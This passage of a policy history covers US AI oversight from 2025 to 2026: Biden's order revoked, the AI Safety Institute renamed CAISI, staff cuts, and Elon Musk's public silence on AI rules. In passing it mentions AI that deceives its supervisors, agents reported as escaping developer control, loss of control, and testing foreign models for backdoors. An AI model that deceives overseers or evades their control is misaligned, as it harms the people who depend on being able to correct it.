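The main provision lost was the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from frontier developers. A company starting a very large training run no longer had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model weights or hand over its red-team results. Owners of the largest computing clusters no longer had to declare them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to put these reports on a regular schedule, but it had not finished the rule, so no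 separate regulation kept the requirements in force. The Defense Production Act, the law Biden had relied on, did not change, so Trump or a later president could use it again for the same purpose.

In *Comment* (2025), a column about Musk published that week, Olson treated the loss as minor, describing the Biden order as "a simple list of requests" that could not legally force technology companies to do anything. That was true of the AI Safety Institute's testing agreements, but the company reports were compulsory.

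### The order of January 23

Three days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy, to promote national security, the economy and "human flourishing". The order is less than two pages long, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the order Trump had just revoked. Trump also wrote that American AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Musk had complained about such bias for years, so the new policy reflected one of his views on AI, but not his concern about safety, which was what the advocates cared about.

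Trump gave three officials 180 days, until July 22, to write an action plan to achieve this goal. They were the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (Kratsios's post), the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (Sacks's) and the national security adviser. Other White House officials and agency heads would contribute. Trump gave Musk and DOGE no role in the plan.

The same three officials had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. The agency responsible would then suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Until that was done, it had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

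This gave the reviewers wide discretion. Those who wanted to keep government testing of frontier models could argue that finding out whether a model helps with biological weapons serves national security, one of the policy's stated aims, while those who wanted to end it could call any extra work for American companies an obstacle to dominance. Trump's text supports both arguments, and the choice between them was largely up to Sacks and Kratsios. Musk might have been able to sway a decision like this by speaking up.

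### What ended and what survived

By January 2025 federal agencies had already carried out much of Biden's AI order. Many of its instructions were one-time tasks due within the first year, such as writing guidance or setting up programs. Revoking the order did not undo that work but did expose it to review. After Trump's order of January 23, the main pieces of Biden's AI policy stood as follows.

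| Part of Biden's AI policy | Position after January 23, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Company reports on frontier training, model weights and red-team results | Ended, with no replacement |
| Reports on the largest computing clusters | Ended, with no replacement |
| Proposed Commerce Department rule on regular reporting | Unfinished, and the order behind it was gone |
| Budget office memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, on how agencies use and buy AI | Finished and still in force, with revisions due by March 24 |
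| AI Safety Institute and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Still in place, but open to review |
| October 2024 national security memorandum on AI | Still in force, but under review, with recommendations due by March 6 |
| Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025, on AI infrastructure | Still in force |

The AI Safety Institute survived partly because neither of Trump's orders mentioned it. The Commerce Department had set it up to support its work under the Biden order, so the reviewers could count it among the actions they had to examine, but neither order required anyone to close it. CJR had reported in November that the institute's supporters still hoped Trump would not gut it, and at the end of January that remained possible. The institute could go on testing models that companies chose to share, although developers no longer had to tell the government that such models existed.

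The national security memorandum mattered to the institute because it contained the instruction to test at least two frontier models by a deadline in April. Trump had ordered his national security adviser to review every such memorandum from the Biden years for harm to national security and "American values" and to recommend which ones to rescind. Until someone acted on those recommendations, the instruction to test companies' models remained in effect, even though the White House had canceled compulsory reporting by those companies.

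Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an infrastructure order to speed up the building of the facilities that AI needs. It lasted until July 23, 2025, according to the notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump evidently did not feel obliged in his first week to cancel everything Biden had done on AI. He canceled the order he had campaigned against, which was also the one that imposed duties on frontier developers, but left the infrastructure order in place for six months.

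### Transformer's appeal to Musk

In an opinion article published as Trump took office, Transformer questioned whether Musk still cared about AI safety. It wrote that he did not appear to have posted about AI policy once since the election, while people who dismissed his concerns were filling administration jobs. Whether he had depends on what counts as policy, since he had reposted his interview clip about Altman in mid-November and defended Krishnan in December. But neither was an argument about rules for frontier models, so the article's main point stands.

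Transformer considered whether people had overstated Musk's influence with Trump, but thought this unlikely given his work on DOGE and other projects. It preferred the explanation that he was focused on other priorities. It argued that a person who believed there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and who had influence with the president, was guilty of a "stunning abdication of responsibility" if he spent his time on something else. Given Musk's own estimate of the risk, this argument is hard to reject if he could have made a difference. Transformer inferred that he could from his success with DOGE, but Trump had already wanted to cut government. Persuading Trump to supervise an industry he had promised to deregulate would have been much harder.

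Transformer argued that Musk should press Trump to appoint people who took catastrophic risk seriously, if only as a counterweight to the Andreessen Horowitz camp, since undoing the existing appointments would be difficult. It also wanted him to work on AI policy himself, perhaps by taking over the AI half of Sacks's job. The article acknowledged that running xAI would give him conflicts of interest, but added drily that "in this administration, such difficulties seem easy enough to overcome". ARI had asked for safeguards when it proposed Musk as an adviser. By January Transformer was ready to do without them, which suggests that it saw few other routes into the White House.

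### The AI Policy Institute's polling

Transformer also argued that voters sided with Musk. It cited polling by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in which 62 percent of voters wanted the administration to focus on Musk's AI policy proposals and 11 percent preferred Andreessen's. Among Republicans, 76 percent preferred Musk's views and 81 percent wanted him to devote "significant time" to AI policy.

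These figures call for caution because Transformer did not give the question wording, sample size or dates, or say who, if anyone, commissioned them. The wording matters a great deal because few voters could have described Andreessen's or Musk's AI policy without help from the pollster. Musk was also far more famous than Andreessen and very popular among Republicans that winter, so some of the 76 percent may have been endorsing him rather than his ideas about AI.

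AIPI also has its own position. In *New Poll*, an announcement of earlier results, it wrote that it would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers, and that politicians had an incentive to support "AI slowdown policies" because most voters did. Its numbers may still be accurate, but its position is a reason to want to see the poll questions.

The questions are available for another poll that AIPI conducted that month for Transformer. AIPI (2025) surveyed 1,228 people through online panels from January 19 to 21, weighted the answers by education, age, gender, race and 2020 vote, and reported a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. None of the published questions mentions Musk or Andreessen, so the 62 percent figure came either from a different survey or from a question that AIPI did not release with the rest.

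Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* led with the result that 73 percent supported compulsory safety measures and approval by a government board before release. Support was 74 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. The proposed system was much stricter than the referee Musk had described, who could only raise an alarm. But respondents had to choose between that system and no regulation of developers, which 7 percent picked. AIPI's description of the safety mandates mentioned preventing bioweapons and cyberattacks, while its description of no regulation mentioned no benefits. When the alternative was a temporary ban on building larger AI systems, the share choosing safety mandates fell to 58 percent.

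Republicans were less enthusiastic about the oversight that already existed. AIPI described the AI Safety Institute's work favorably and asked whether Congress should make the institute permanent by law. Among Republicans, 48 percent said yes, 14 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure. Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one, which would have been useful to anyone lobbying Trump to keep the institute. The result also suggests that he could close it without angering many of his voters.

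### Musk's response to the revocation

In November, Parmy Olson had predicted that Musk's fears would lead Trump to replace the Biden order with something similar. Trump signed a replacement on January 23 that contained no safety checks. The next day, the Herald in Everett, Washington, ran Olson's column on what had gone wrong. She wrote that Musk had been "conspicuously silent" about the revocation, and that this showed he put political capital and his business interests first.

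Musk's silence does not prove that much. He may have spoken to Trump privately, or agreed with Tegmark that the Biden order was too weak to be worth defending. But Tegmark wanted binding standards in its place, and Musk had told Tucker Carlson in October that he would push for a regulatory body with insight into AI companies. If he did, the appointments and the two orders showed no sign of it.

In public, Musk was busy with his own AI business. By mid-February, Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reported, he was promising to release Grok 3 "in a week or two" and claiming that it beat every model yet released. He and a group of investors had also offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Transformer thought he wanted less to buy them than to force OpenAI to value them fairly as it converted to a for-profit company. The same week, JD Vance told an international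 AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

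## Cuts and a new name for the AI Safety Institute, February to June 2025

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, tried to protect the AI Safety Institute (AISI) before she left office. In November 2024, two weeks after the election, she spoke in San Francisco at the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she called the work "bigger than politics" because nobody gains when terrorists get hold of dangerous AI. CJR quoted her as saying, "I don't care what political party you're in."

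Much of her speech could have appealed to Republicans. She pointed out that AISI was not a regulator, that companies had asked for it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered for its tests. AISI and its British counterpart had just published their first joint test of an advanced model. She also argued that testing would build trust in AI and make heavy regulation less likely. But she also said that if governments could not certify an AI system as safe, "it shouldn't be released." AISI had no power to block a release, so anyone who suspected it would become a licensing agency could have quoted her.

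Other people also expected the institute to last. According to SecurityWeek, industry groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft mostly liked the Commerce Department's voluntary approach and wanted Congress to write AISI's work into law. Heather West, a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on that work. Haven (2024) was less confident in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, describing uncertainty surrounding the San Francisco meeting.

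### The dismissals at NIST

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, left on February 5, 2025, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). AISI had not yet lost anyone to budget cuts. The following week, the administration left AISI's staff out of the Paris summit where JD Vance spoke about AI opportunity.

On February 19, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that NIST, AISI's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the offices that handled subsidies and research under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. Axios concluded that the cuts would leave AISI "gutted". NIST was targeting probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and easier to dismiss. AISI was barely a year old, so most of its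 staff probably fell into this group.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was less definite. It reported that up to about 500 people might lose their jobs and that some had already received verbal notice, but that officials had not settled the final number. Cuts of that size would be about 15 percent of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. AISI's staff "could also face cuts", it wrote. Fortune (2025) went further than either report, calling the institute "effectively done for".

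On March 3, NIST cut 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number planned. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. AISI mainly employed scientists and engineers to test models, so this round seems to have missed them. Neither Axios nor Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) mentioned any AISI employee among the 73. The threat of larger cuts may still have done harm, since people who can test frontier models can easily find better-paid work, and Axios doubted that dismissed science and technology staff would be keen to return to government.

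### DOGE's part in the dismissals

Route Fifty reported that the Commerce Department, newly led by Howard Lutnick, dismissed the 73. This mattered legally because a federal court in California had just ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, could not order other agencies to fire people. The personnel office then revised its guidance to make clear that it was not requiring dismissals. One dismissed employee complained that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it". But the ruling was about orders from the personnel office, and the dismissals were officially Commerce's own decision.

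These reports mainly describe DOGE as the force behind the wider campaign of cuts. Fortune linked the planned cuts at NIST to that campaign. Axios wrote that DOGE was "taking a wrecking ball to the federal government", and that Musk's team had asked some workers dismissed elsewhere to come back after realizing that their work was critical. None of the reports shows DOGE choosing which NIST employees to dismiss, or Musk making any decision about AISI or trying to protect it.

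The evidence supports a limited charge against Musk. He led a government-wide drive to cut staff that put AISI at risk, as advocates had feared when Trump put him in charge of DOGE. AISI was the federal office most like the independent referee Musk had asked for in 2023. It was tiny and cutting it would have saved almost nothing, so an adviser who cared a great deal about it could easily have asked for an exemption.

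### New instructions to research partners

AISI did much of its research with a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, which the Biden administration had set up in February 2024. NIST listed the consortium's five areas of work as evaluations, red-teaming, risk management for generative AI, the safety and security of models, and synthetic content such as deepfakes.

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety" and now asked members to work on reducing "ideological bias". Trump had used that phrase in his AI order of January 23, and Musk shared the complaint. Wired did not report that NIST had told anyone to stop testing models for dangerous abilities.

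The administration took the same line in July, when Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI models with "ideological agendas" (Michigan Public, 2025). Under his AI Action Plan, which he had commissioned in January, NIST was to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and, according to Brookings, remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Brookings thought the policy itself sounded like top-down censorship. Just after the election, Adam Thierer had predicted roughly this kind of pressure.

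Most of what the administration cut from these documents concerned social harms rather than catastrophic ones. The cuts still affected work on extinction risk, because the phrase "AI safety" covered both kinds of harm, and an official who wanted to fund research on loss of control now had to find another name for it.

In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's title, renaming it the NIST AI Consortium. It said the consortium would focus on "AI innovation and adoption" and invited new members. FedScoop saw this as part of a "trend away from safety", but the six new task groups it listed only partly support that view. One covers chemical and biological security, which had no separate group among the original five. The others cover testing and evaluation; measurement science; risks and impacts; documentation; and the bias and limitations of generative tools. Red-teaming and synthetic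 content no longer have their own groups, although the testing group could take on red-teaming.

### The renaming in June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with the Biden years. Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

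Companies could ignore AISI's standards, so the standards had never limited anyone. In the same statement, Lutnick promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards", which was close to what Raimondo had said AISI was for. The list of tasks below his remarks shows what changed more clearly than the remarks do.

| Task | AISI under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
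|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary tests for risks to national security and public safety | Voluntary, unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", with these three as examples |
| Foreign models | Not among the tasks Raimondo described | Assess rivals' systems for capability, security flaws, hidden access and foreign influence |
| Standards | Voluntary | Voluntary, with NIST helping industry to develop them |
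| Foreign regulation | Work with other governments on shared methods and rules | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules for American technology |

Testing changed the least. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, as AISI had, and would be industry's main government contact for testing, a role Biden had given AISI in October 2024. It would also work on testing methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

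The word "demonstrable" could still matter, because a tester can show today whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or break into a network. It is much harder to show that a future model will escape human control, the danger Max Tegmark and Musk had stressed. Biden's order had listed evasion of human control as a danger, and Lutnick left it out. But his three dangers were only examples, so CAISI could study loss of control if its leaders chose to. By late 2026 the press was reporting cases of AI agents escaping their developers' control, which made that risk easier to call demonstrable.

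The work on foreign models gave the center a task that few Republicans would oppose. Lutnick asked it to look for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider get into a system or change how it behaves, and to track how widely people were adopting foreign AI. This fit the advice some AI safety strategists had given after the election to choose projects that also served national security. Examining a Chinese model takes much the same skills as examining an American one. But the center had a small budget, so work on Chinese systems left less time for the American companies that were furthest ahead.

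The two administrations described nearly the same work on voluntary standards in opposite terms. Raimondo had defended the standards as a way to promote safety without slowing companies down, while Lutnick presented them as an end to limits on companies. Neither administration gave the office power to enforce them.

Lutnick reversed the policy on foreign regulation. Raimondo had wanted governments to agree on "international best practices and rules of the road". Lutnick told CAISI to represent American interests against other countries' rules and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This was a setback for anyone who hoped for a treaty. Otto Barten's plan, for example, needed the safety institutes of several countries to work together, and the American institute now had instructions to resist foreign rules it considered burdensome.

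### Whether the safety mission survived

Observers immediately disagreed about what the new name meant. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had petitioned Trump to appoint Musk as an AI adviser, welcomed it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025) argued that it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. A contributor to Tech Policy Press thought the government was no longer interested in working with others on AI safety, at home or abroad.

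ARI had a reason to be polite, because it still wanted to influence the people running the center. Carvao's argument relied heavily on the choice of words, but an administration that disliked the word "safety" might have changed the name whether or not it meant to change the work. On the evidence of June 2025 alone, ARI was closer to the truth about testing, and Tech Policy Press was largely right about international cooperation. CAISI's record since then provides more evidence.

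The best evidence that testing continued came in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center would evaluate models before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. CAISI now had agreements with five major developers, up from the two AISI had announced under Biden. By October CAISI also had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, which grew out of an executive order Trump signed that year.

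CAISI's description of its own priorities is harder to reconcile with a safety mission. In a presentation dated March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI in the American economy
- shaping international conditions to favor American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

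Only the fourth item on the list comes close to the work Raimondo had described, and none mentions weapons or loss of control. But CAISI announced the new testing agreements less than six weeks later, so a short list on a slide is weak evidence that CAISI had given up testing. The list suggests how officials wanted the center to appear in an administration that valued AI dominance.

The loss of public reports was more damaging. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's new order. Members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports in August. In November the center was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for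 AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Musk had wanted a referee that could "at least sound the alarm". A tester that reports only to the government can still warn officials, but the public and Congress cannot know whether anyone acted on the warning.

The center also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Nobody had filled the post permanently by November. ABC News put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. The budget was no larger than in 2024, when AISI had agreements with only two developers. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tested, had asked policymakers to give the center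 more money.

In the fall the administration changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match a wider change in federal terminology. The government had begun to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

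The White House was also gaining control of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the center: Michael Kratsios, the science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three of the center's senior officials would now move to the White House and report to them. An unnamed White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

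Critics feared that political appointees would change or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the center more attention and money. Both are possible, but the end of public reports makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss, because outsiders can no longer compare what the testers found with what the White House decided.

This record fits ARI's reading of the 2025 renaming better than Carvao's. Testing continued and reached more companies, under a name the administration was willing to defend. Apart from the loss of international cooperation, the most serious losses for safety came a year later, when officials stopped the public reports and began moving control to the White House. West's prediction of no "180" on the technical work was also fairly accurate. The testing had the companies' support and a clear national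 security use, and both would have counted in its favor whether or not Musk spoke up for it.

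## What Musk said and did about AI rules, January 2025 to April 2026

Throughout the first fifteen months of Trump's second term, Musk kept warning that AI could destroy humanity, including in an interview at the White House, on podcasts, at Davos and in court. But he took almost no public position on the decisions governments were making about AI. Transformer complained about this as Trump took office. In mid-February, CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?* (2025) described him as fairly consistent in wanting controls on existential risk but not on speech, and expressed doubt that the new administration agreed with him.

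### Warnings about AI danger

In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, interviewed Musk for his podcast. They recorded it at the White House, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*. When Cruz asked how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, Musk answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent" within five to ten years, as Damian Reilly reported in the Spectator. Musk had given similar odds during the campaign, but without a deadline. He also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had always thought AI would be much smarter than humans and an existential risk.

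Cruz was better placed than most members of Congress to act on Musk's warning, because he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the country's technology legislation. He had heard the warning directly from Musk and later repeated it on a television talk show, but he still wanted fewer rules. By June he was leading the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. His position ran counter to Max Tegmark's earlier argument in Lisbon that political leaders only needed to learn about the danger.

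At Davos in January 2026, Musk said people needed to be "very careful with robotics" and did not want to end up in the film *The Terminator*. In the same session, he predicted that robots would outnumber humans and bring an economic boom. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld (2026) noted that governments in Europe and Asia were then investigating or banning Grok for producing sexually explicit images.

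Musk gave his fullest account of the danger in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that it would be "foolish to assume" people could keep control of it after that. He said they could only try to give it good values. He thought an AI whose mission was to understand the universe would want humanity to survive, because people are more interesting to study than rocks.

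Patel asked why such an AI would not find robots, or something it could make out of us, even more interesting. He also pointed out that a system could be truthful about physics and still lie to the people supervising it. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. He wanted engineers to build "debuggers" that could trace why a model had made a mistake or tried to deceive someone, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. A company can take these technical measures by itself, without a government checking the results.

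Later Patel asked what limits companies should put on governments' use of their AI. Musk replied that government was perhaps the biggest danger in AI and robotics, because a state could use them to suppress its people. He proposed limited government, with each branch checking the others. He did not mention the official referee he had asked for earlier, and his answer sounded very different from that request. But he may still have wanted one, since Patel had asked what governments might do with AI, not whether they should inspect the companies making it.

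Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thought this fear of government made little sense alongside a belief that AI would take over anyway. He quoted a reply to Musk by Rob Bensinger, an advocate of halting the most advanced AI. Bensinger wrote that people could call for an international ban on building superintelligence instead of hoping AI would find them worth keeping. Musk knew the option existed, having signed a letter in 2023 asking for a pause, but in this interview he treated the arrival of uncontrollable AI as something to prepare for.

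On April 28, 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury in Oakland that AI "could kill us all" and used *The Terminator* to illustrate the bad outcome and *Star Trek* the good one, according to Roytburg (2026). He had given similar warnings for years. But this one also helped his case, which rested partly on his account of why he had co-founded OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence of what he wanted from Washington.

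### Stargate, the Gulf deal and the break with Trump

Musk was willing to challenge the administration on AI when OpenAI stood to benefit. On January 21, 2025, the second day of his term and the day after he revoked the Biden order, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. Within hours Musk publicly contradicted him, posting on X that the companies did not have the money. Musk said nothing in public that week about the end of compulsory reporting on frontier models.

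Musk reportedly tried something more forceful in May, when OpenAI and several partners were negotiating a huge data center project in Abu Dhabi. *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, a Wall Street Journal report by Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown based on unnamed sources, describes a call between Musk and officials at G42, the Emirati company involved. He allegedly told them that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included xAI. A brother of the UAE's president controlled G42, so Musk would have been warning a close American partner about what the US president was going to do.

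CNBC, also citing an unnamed person, gave a similar account and reported that the announcement was delayed several days while the White House and others dealt with Musk's objections. Its source may have been one of the Journal's. Asked about the episode, the White House press secretary praised the agreement and did not mention Musk. If the reports are accurate, Musk used his closeness to Trump to bargain over an AI project but got only a short delay, and OpenAI and its partners still won the deal.

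Federal spending took up far more of his time, but he told Patel that even there his power to enact reform had not been that enormous. "I'm not the president," he said, and he complained that cutting even obvious waste was extremely difficult. Part of his hope for DOGE was that it would slow the growth of the national debt long enough for AI and robots to rescue the economy, not that it would allow time to make AI safe.

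By the time the Journal's story appeared, Musk had announced he was leaving the administration, according to Ynet's *Musk tried to influence major OpenAI deal during Trump's Mideast visit*. Trump held a farewell press conference with him in the Oval Office on May 30, 2025. Within a week they were insulting each other online. Musk attacked Trump's tax and spending bill because it would add to the national debt, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies.

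Musk had been one of the most powerful people in Washington for the first four months of the term. His estrangement from Trump lasted less than four months, and they made up that fall. On September 21 they shook hands and talked at the memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. In February he told Patel that getting Trump elected had been "good for civilization".

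### Four decisions on AI rules

Governments made four important decisions about AI rules between July and December 2025. Musk had earlier supported SB 1047, so he had an obvious reason to comment on each.

| Date | Decision | What it meant for frontier oversight | Public position by Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Senate removes a ten-year bar on state AI laws from the tax bill | States can still regulate frontier developers | None found |
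| July 23 | Trump publishes the AI Action Plan | Fewer regulatory barriers, with some voluntary federal testing | None found, but xAI praised the plan |
| September 29 | California enacts SB 53 | New transparency duties for frontier developers | None found |
| December 11 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Federal pressure on states before Congress has set a national standard | None found |

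The last column rests on a limited set of web searches: three for Musk's view of the ten-year bar, two for a personal statement on the Action Plan, and one each for his views on SB 53 and the December order. None could search his posts on X, where he comments on almost everything, so he may well have mentioned these decisions there in passing. The searches were more likely to find a prominent endorsement or attack. When he backed SB 1047 in August 2024, Fortune (2024) covered his post the next day, including his claim to have been "an advocate for AI regulation" for more than 20 years. The lack of results is therefore fairly good evidence that he did not campaign on these decisions.

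#### The ten-year bar on state laws

Musk's silence on the proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws is the hardest to reconcile with his record. The House passed the bar in May as part of the bill that Musk and Trump were fighting about. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025) reported that it would have stopped states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have blocked SB 1047, had Newsom signed it, and any later bill like it. Biden's order had been revoked and no federal law had replaced it, so states were the most likely source of binding rules on frontier developers.

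Other technology leaders took sides on the bar. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) named Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, in its account of the industry's push for it. Many of Trump's most loyal supporters opposed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was in it, then called the provision a "violation of state rights". Senator Marsha Blackburn and the conservative activist Mike Davis led the opposition on the right, according to *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*, an Associated Press story published by MarketBeat. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Republican critics worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

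Musk attacked other parts of the bill that night. *Trump slams Elon Musk as his megabill drops AI protections* described dozens of his messages, some of which tagged House Republicans. The posts it described were about those lawmakers and about government subsidies, which Musk said Tesla and SpaceX could do without. Opponents of the bar on state AI rules defeated it without his help, though he would have risked very little by criticizing it, since he disliked the bill, had already fallen out with the president and would have had plenty of company on the right.

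#### The AI Action Plan

When Trump published the AI Action Plan three weeks later, xAI called it "a positive step toward removing regulatory barriers" that would allow faster innovation. The White House included the statement in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of compliments from companies and trade groups. The statement is weak evidence of Musk's own opinion, because a company that sells to the government has good reason to be polite about the president's plans. But xAI could choose which parts of the plan to praise. The plan also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, which was close to what Musk had asked for in 2023. xAI instead praised the removal of regulatory barriers, in almost the same words as TechNet, an industry lobby group on the same list.

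#### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that mainly required transparency from frontier developers. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators softened it further. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of models used only internally from the public disclosures. Companies would instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, which would keep them confidential.

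Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would have preferred federal rules. Two industry groups opposed the bill and others wanted changes. AiNews listed xAI among the companies the bill would cover and noted that Newsom had not said whether he would sign. Another endorsement from Musk might have been useful at that point, because he owned one of those companies and Republicans listened to him. SB 53 also required much less of xAI than the bill he had endorsed a year earlier. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and the California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as a law that would protect the public while helping the industry grow.

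#### The December order

Trump then moved against state AI laws himself, signing an executive order on December 11 that called on Congress to create a national framework. Under the order, the administration had to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" coming from the states until a national standard existed. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quoted Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, who accused David Sacks of misleading the president after failing twice to get "AI Amnesty" through Congress.

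At the signing, Trump said AI developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). No federal body was responsible for approving frontier models, so the order threatened state oversight without yet replacing it. Cruz, Sacks and Howard Lutnick stood with Trump in the Oval Office. Musk had been back on good terms with Trump for more than two months by then, so their quarrel can't explain his silence.

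### xAI's safety record and lawsuits

Musk could have set an example at xAI without anyone's permission. The company published a draft framework for managing the risks of its models in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August. On July 10 it released Grok 4, which it called the world's most powerful AI model, without the report on safety testing that leading developers usually publish with a major release. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, publicly criticized the omission. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. xAI published a model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, in August.

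The launch came just after Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, an episode that Fortune (2025) connected to Musk's hurry to overtake OpenAI. The posts showed that xAI could not reliably predict how a model it had already released would behave, though offensive posts are a different problem from loss of human control. The episode did little damage to the company's standing in Washington. On July 14 the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

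xAI made one clear commitment to outside safety rules that summer, and it was in Europe. On July 31 it said it would sign one of the three chapters of the EU's code of practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explained that the code is voluntary, but that companies declining to sign miss out on the legal certainty it offers. The chapter xAI chose, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The two it left out, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. xAI said that other parts of the Act and the code were profoundly detrimental to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far, as LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety* reported.

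This choice fits CleanTechnica's earlier description of Musk as supporting controls on catastrophic risk and opposing most other controls. It is the best evidence from this period that he still held that position. Signing also made commercial sense, since the Act's duties applied to xAI in Europe whether or not it signed the code.

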